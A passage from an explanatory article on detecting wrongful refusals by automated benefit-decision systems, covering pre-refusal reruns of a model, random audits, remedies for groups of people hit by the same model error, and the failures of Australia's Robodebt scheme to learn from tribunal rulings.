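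The reversal rate can also depend on what happens after the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The reversal rate there was 67% in 2025. It was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, neither of which has this step. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic step encourages insurers to look carefully at the first appeal. If that is right, a rising reversal rate can mean that insurers' reviewers have improved.

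### Checking refusals before sending them

An agency can look for wrong refusals before it sends the refusal letters. Suppose the invented agency runs the model four more times on each of the 4,200 refused claims, using the same file. If all five runs refuse the claim, the agency sends the letter. If any run grants it, a blind reviewer decides the claim.

Under the Beta assumption used for reruns on appeal, the chance that a wrong refusal is refused again in all four reruns is 0.70 × 0.82 × 0.87 × 0.90, or 45%. For a correct refusal it is 92%. The reviewer gets the remaining 606 cases, which are 330 of the 600 wrong refusals and 276 of the 3,600 correct ones. More than half of her cases are wrong refusals, compared with 14% of all refusals and 40% of appeals.

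She overturns 75% of the wrong refusals and 14% of the correct ones, as before. The people the model refused on all five runs can still appeal. If they appeal at the same rates, 108 of the 270 wrongly refused and 332 of the 3,324 rightly refused ask for a review.

| | Human reviews | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before refusal | 606 | 248 | 39 |
| First appeals after five refusals | 440 | 81 | 47 |
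| Check and first appeals together | 1,046 | 329 | 86 |
| Human appeals alone | 600 | 180 | 50 |

The check requires 446 more reviews than appeals alone. As a result, 149 more people get a payment they are entitled to, and 36 more get one they are not entitled to. At three hours a file, that is about nine hours of an official's time for each additional person correctly paid. The 16,800 reruns would cost about $170 to $1,500, at one to nine cents each.

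The table leaves out further appeals by the about 319 people whom the reviewer refused after the check, 82 of them wrongly. A different official would have to hear these appeals, which would add about 57 reviews at the same appeal rates.

In the other 270 wrong refusals, all five runs agreed, so only an appeal or an audit will reveal the mistake. Of the people refused in these cases, 162 never appeal and 27 appeal and lose. The agency should be careful about telling claimants that all five runs agreed, since this could easily persuade a carer to give up even though about one in 13 unanimous refusals is wrong.

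The result depends on how the model's errors are spread. In the other pattern with the same accuracy and self-agreement, the model always refuses 343 eligible claims, and the check would send the reviewer 255 wrong refusals and miss 345. It would find none of the wrong refusals made by a scoring model or a formula, which gives the same answer every time.

A second model could replace the reruns. If it shared half of the first model's errors, one run on each refusal would grant 300 of the wrongly refused claims and 200 of the rightly refused ones. The reviewer would get 500 cases, slightly fewer than from the reruns, including nearly as many wrong refusals. Some of those wrong refusals would be claims that the first model refuses every time.

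Keeping the review blind is easier at this stage than on appeal because no refusal letter exists yet. The agency would still have to mix in other claims, as with appeals.

### Random audits

In an audit, the agency picks decisions at random, whether or not anyone has complained, and has experienced people decide them again. American unemployment insurance already works this way. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, explains that the US Department of Labor requires every state to sample its refusals each week. States sort the refusals into those over past earnings, those over how the job ended and all others, and audit at least 150 of each a year. The audits are meant to find faults that affect the whole system. Under the department's guidelines, states also sample claims they have paid. This is the only check described here that would find the invented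 agency's 400 wrong grants.

If 14% of the agency's refusals are wrong, a sample of 150 will usually give an estimate between 8% and 20%. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that is mostly right from one like Michigan's, where most of the automated fraud findings were false, but not to detect an improvement from 14% to 11%.

When most refusals are correct, auditors' errors can make the error rate look much higher than it is. Suppose the agency audits 150 of the unanimous refusals and about 11 are wrong. An official as accurate as the blind reviewer would mark 8 of those 11 as wrong, along with 19 of the 139 correct ones. She would report an error rate of about 19%, when the true rate is 7.5%. Two officials should therefore decide each file separately and settle their differences. Someone should also phone the claimant, because the carer's file shows only 24 hours and an audit of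 the file alone would pass her refusal.

A fault that affects 1% of refusals has a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 150 sampled files. A scanner fault that spoiled four of the 4,200 files has about a 14% chance of appearing in the sample. Appeals are more likely to reveal the scanner fault. If each of the four people affected has a 40% chance of appealing and then a 75% chance of winning, there is a 76% chance that at least one wins.

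Hausman proposed that the Board of Immigration Appeals review a random selection of cases as well as those that people appeal. Courts wait for someone to complain, but the Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration already selects some cases at random. Hausman suggested starting with judges' decisions on requests for more time. These usually follow a short exchange in the courtroom, so the Board could read the transcript and correct the decision before it did any damage.

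Courts can't find these wrong decisions for an agency. They see only about 3% of the decisions by Social Security's judges and 0.03% of those by Medicare's hearing office, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. The article still defends court review, because judges who see the same problem in several appeals can press the agency to fix it everywhere.

### What one successful appeal reveals about other claims

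When a model misreads a diary, the same version with the same instructions has probably read every similar diary, and may have misread those too. A successful appeal against a model is therefore evidence that people who never complained also received wrong decisions. This is less true of an official's mistake, because her colleagues may read similar diaries correctly.

Suppose that 120 of the 270 unanimous wrong refusals happened because the model classes supervision as company. At the usual rates, 48 of these people appeal and 36 win. If the agency treats each appeal as a separate matter, the other 84 stay refused. After the first successful appeal, it could instead look for the other 119 people refused because of the same mistake.

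The agency first has to find the cause of the error. The reviewer should record whether she overturned the refusal because of a wrong fact, a wrong rule or a misreading, or because she weighed a close case differently. The agency can then rerun the original file ten times. If the results split, chance played a part. If the model refuses every time, staff can make one change at a time, such as adding the missing sheet, updating the threshold or stating that supervision counts, and rerun the file after each. A change that turns the refusals into grants is probably the remedy.

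The next step is to select the affected cases, which is harder for some causes than others. For the outdated threshold, a database search for refusals since April with between 20 and 30 hours of care would be enough. Supervision is harder to search for because carers describe it in different ways. A search for "sat with" would miss the woman who wrote "kept an eye on him". The agency could use the model to check every refused file for diary entries about staying with someone for safety, which is simpler than deciding the claim. Officials should then read a random sample of the files that the search left out. If they find affected people there, the search was too narrow. The search should also cover people who appealed and lost.

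If the error happened by chance, the agency has no common feature to search for. The affected group is everyone with a close claim, and the agency can find many of them by rerunning the model on refused claims, as in the check before refusal.

Before deciding the cases again, the agency has to correct the system and test it on claims with known answers. Telling the model that supervision counts could lead it to grant the claim of a man who was only keeping his mother company. Until the correction passes the test, officials should decide any claim that depends on it.

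The agency can then run the affected claims through the corrected system and have a person review any it still refuses. It shouldn't wait for people to apply again, since those who did not appeal may not reapply either. Payments should go back to the date of the original claim.

Finally, everyone in the group, including people whose refusal stands, should get a letter that explains what went wrong and gives them a new appeal period. If the agency also publishes a description of the fault, advisers can recognise clients whom the search missed.

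### Robodebt

Australian officials could have taken these steps with Robodebt, since every debt that rested on income averaging alone had the same defect. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the two didn't match, it could issue a debt notice automatically. As in Michigan, averaging misrepresented the earnings of people with irregular work. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

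The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 appealed debt decisions in the year to March 2017. The count covered debts to Centrelink, the benefits office, in general, so the 36% rate can't be read as Robodebt's error rate. But the tribunal's reasons in the averaging cases applied to everyone whose debt had been calculated that way.

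The royal commission found that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times. The department kept using averaging. The decisions of the tribunal's first tier were not public, but the department could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions are. Because the government neither followed the rulings nor appealed, it avoided publicity, and other people with the same kind of debt could not learn that someone had successfully challenged one.

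Nobody had the job of noticing the pattern either. The New Daily reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling, and that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions each. The commission found that neither her department nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had any system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or raising important ones with senior staff.

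The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. Officials had begun about 220,000 reviews of people's income before then and began about 929,000 afterwards, according to a footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. When the court dealt with the settlement, it said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing and getting a final answer.

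An outside check also failed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two officials. Anyone who audits an automated system from outside should therefore draw the sample and collect the records directly, rather than rely on the agency's account of them.

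The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman and that the Ombudsman have a stronger power to obtain information. It also recommended that both departments have systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions that matter for other people. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

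A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four federal agencies that account for most of the tribunal's work. None had a public plan for learning from the cases it lost. When agencies disagreed with a ruling, they usually carried it out and did nothing more unless they thought it significant. They also paid little attention to cases that ended without a ruling. Up to 81% of second-tier reviews of benefit decisions ended in a settlement, and the agencies did not generally keep detailed records of the reasons. A settlement can be good for the claimant, but an agency that settles its weakest cases without recording why loses evidence that would help it find others in the same position. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior staff on reversals, settlements and withdrawals.

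That report has a postscript about a dispute over income apportionment, another method of assigning people's earnings to the periods in which they claimed benefits. In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating the affected debts. In October the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's.
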